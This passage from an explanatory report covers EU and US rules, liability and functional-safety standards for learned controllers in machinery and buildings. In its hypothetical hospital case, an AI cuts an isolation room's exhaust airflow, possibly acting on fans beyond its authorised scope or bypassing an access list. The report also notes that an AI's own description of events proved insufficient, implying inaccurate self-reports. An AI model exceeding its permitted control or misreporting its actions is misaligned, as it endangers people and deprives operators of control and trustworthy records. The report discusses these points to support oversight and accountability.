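
| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New EU product liability rules | Faulty control software that injures someone |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A self-learning safety function on a press |
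| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the AI Act, including critical infrastructure | A fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products | A combustion optimiser in a gas appliance |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | A camera system that stops a robot |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the two high-risk dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Those standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one has been published so far, on quality management.

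High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect for them are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The recital that explains the exemption for existing systems doesn't mention models that retrain themselves, as the cooling controller in Trane's building trials did every day. An owner who relies on this exemption should keep a record of every model version.

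### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most equipment with powered moving parts, including presses, conveyors and air-handling units.

The regulation has special rules for "self-evolving" behaviour. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent assessment body must examine it before sale. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, to be kept for one year, and a log of safety-software versions, to be kept for five years.

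Under another rule, the manufacturer sets the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment, much like an authority table that the AI can't edit. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. The model doesn't change in the plant, but its behaviour still comes from data instead of written rules. A manufacturer that treats it as exempt takes a legal risk.

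The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace risk prevention body, manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. For about 18 months from January 2027, machines will be subject to the rules on self-evolving behaviour but not to the broader AI requirements.

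### Who pays for the damage

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

When courts judge whether a learned controller was defective, they have to consider its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself, so an integrator who retrains a vendor's model for a new purpose could take on the vendor's liability.

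Records also affect the outcome of lawsuits. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor without usable logs may therefore be worse off than one whose logs show a minor fault.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for work. If a controller cracks a load of timber or stops a production line, the company has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on ordinary national law.

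### What functional-safety standards demand

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, such as a valve closing when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Under both standards, engineers start by working out how often a hazard could occur, decide how much the protection must reduce the risk, and assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. They specify, build, test and maintain the protection to match that level, and reassess it whenever something changes.

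For protection that acts rarely, each level corresponds to a maximum probability of failure when needed. If a function passes $n$ representative tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The last column shows the number of tests this implies:

| Level | Must fail less often than | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | About 30 |
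| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the simulated mixing unit, which would put its failure rate at no more than about 5%. That is low enough for SIL 1 but five times the limit for SIL 2. The estimate holds only if the five simulated faults represent everything that can happen in the plant, and they don't. The SIL limit also covers the sensor and the valve, so a valve that is jammed 1% of the time would use up the whole SIL 2 allowance by itself.

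SIL 2 requires protection that acts continuously to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one machine. Testing conventional safety software for that long is impractical too, so engineers justify its safety by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and checking that code.

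A learned model is hard to check against a safety requirement because nobody writes a rule for each situation, so there is no line of code to compare with the requirement. Retraining can change the response to any input, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Adding copies of the model doesn't help much, because identical models make the same mistake on the same reading. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, though it doesn't forbid every use of AI.

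CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety certification standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that existing AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

No simple switch can recognise a person in a robot cell from a camera image, and a learned model may protect people better than no protection at all. TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, therefore sorts AI by how it is used and by how far existing safety methods can check it. A follow-up series, TS 22440, is meant to turn this approach into requirements.

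Until such requirements are settled, the easier solution is to keep the AI outside the safety function. Under IEC 61511, a plant can credit its ordinary control equipment with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, so a plant that needs more has to add a separate safety system. The plant can then let an AI run the process, as Yokogawa says Aramco's Fadhili plant does, with the safety system in place. IEC 61508's figures for rarely used protection apply only up to one demand a year, where a demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. An AI that runs the process close to the trip point could exceed that limit, so the plant should count demands before and after it installs the AI.

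### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk category. US rules apply to the workplace, the plant or the building, whether or not AI is involved. Federal workplace-safety law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals must also assess changes to the process, including its technology and equipment, before making them. Replacing a fixed controller with a learned one would normally require this assessment.

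State and local governments adopt building codes, and liability for defective products is mainly a matter of state law. Some states have begun to write rules specifically for AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk-management policy, and refers them to recognised frameworks such as NIST's.

A US plant can introduce a closed-loop controller without first checking whether the controller itself belongs to a regulated class. But after an accident, a court or inspector may ask whether the plant followed recognised practice, and voluntary documents such as CISA's guidance could then be relevant evidence.

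### One reversed airflow

Suppose an EU hospital installs a new energy-saving AI in spring 2027. One night at 02:00, it reduces an isolation room's exhaust airflow below the supply airflow, and air flows into the corridor. A pressure alarm sounds at 02:05, and the duty operator acknowledges it without investigating. A nurse calls at 02:40, and the operator restores the exhaust by 02:45. Months later, the nurse develops tuberculosis.

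Four parties had some control over what happened. Their exact legal duties vary by country and contract, but a reasonable division would be:

| Party | What it had to do | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | State where the product may be used, test updates, warn customers of known faults | Instructions for use, test results, version history, notices sent |
| Integrator | Give the AI access only to the agreed equipment and prove that other commands fail | Access list, commissioning tests with forbidden commands |
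| Building owner | Assess the infection risk, decide what the AI may control, train staff | Risk assessment, signed authority table, training records |
| Operator | Respond to the alarm, override the AI, report the event | Alarm and override logs, shift notes |

If the authority table gave the AI no control of the isolation-room fans but the access list did, the mistake was probably the integrator's. If the owner asked to include the fans to save energy, the integrator can show that request, though it should have questioned it. If the vendor sold the product only for offices and the hospital used it anyway, the vendor has a stronger defence. If a vendor update let the AI bypass the access list, the vendor's version history should show when that began.

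The operator's 40-minute delay prolonged the exposure but didn't cause the reversal. Training records and alarm logs would show whether the operator ignored a clear warning or had received 30 false ones that night. Zech and colleagues say that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. They can explain failures only if someone has given them the records.

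The nurse doesn't have to resolve all this before making a claim. EU employers must assess risks to their workers, including infection, and the nurse may have a claim under national rules on workplace injury. The nurse could also sue the vendor under the new liability rules, but would have to show that the AI was defective and that the infection came from that room. The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but they can't take away the nurse's right to compensation from a manufacturer.

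The records for the minutes around 02:00 should show the readings the AI received, the model version, the command it requested, what the safety layer did with that command, the command that took effect, and the measured pressure difference. CISA recommends that an AI have an identity in the logs separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. If the AI and the operators shared one account, the log would not show which of them cut the exhaust. The AI's own description of events isn't enough, as the Korean runs showed.

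This controller is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's logging rules would not apply and the hospital should require these records in its contracts. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's minimum retention period for logs is only six months. Tuberculosis can take years to develop, and the new liability rules allow claims for slow-developing injuries for up to 25 years. Keeping the records for all 25 years would take only about one gigabyte of storage, based on twelve 100-byte values every 15 minutes, or about 42 megabytes a year.
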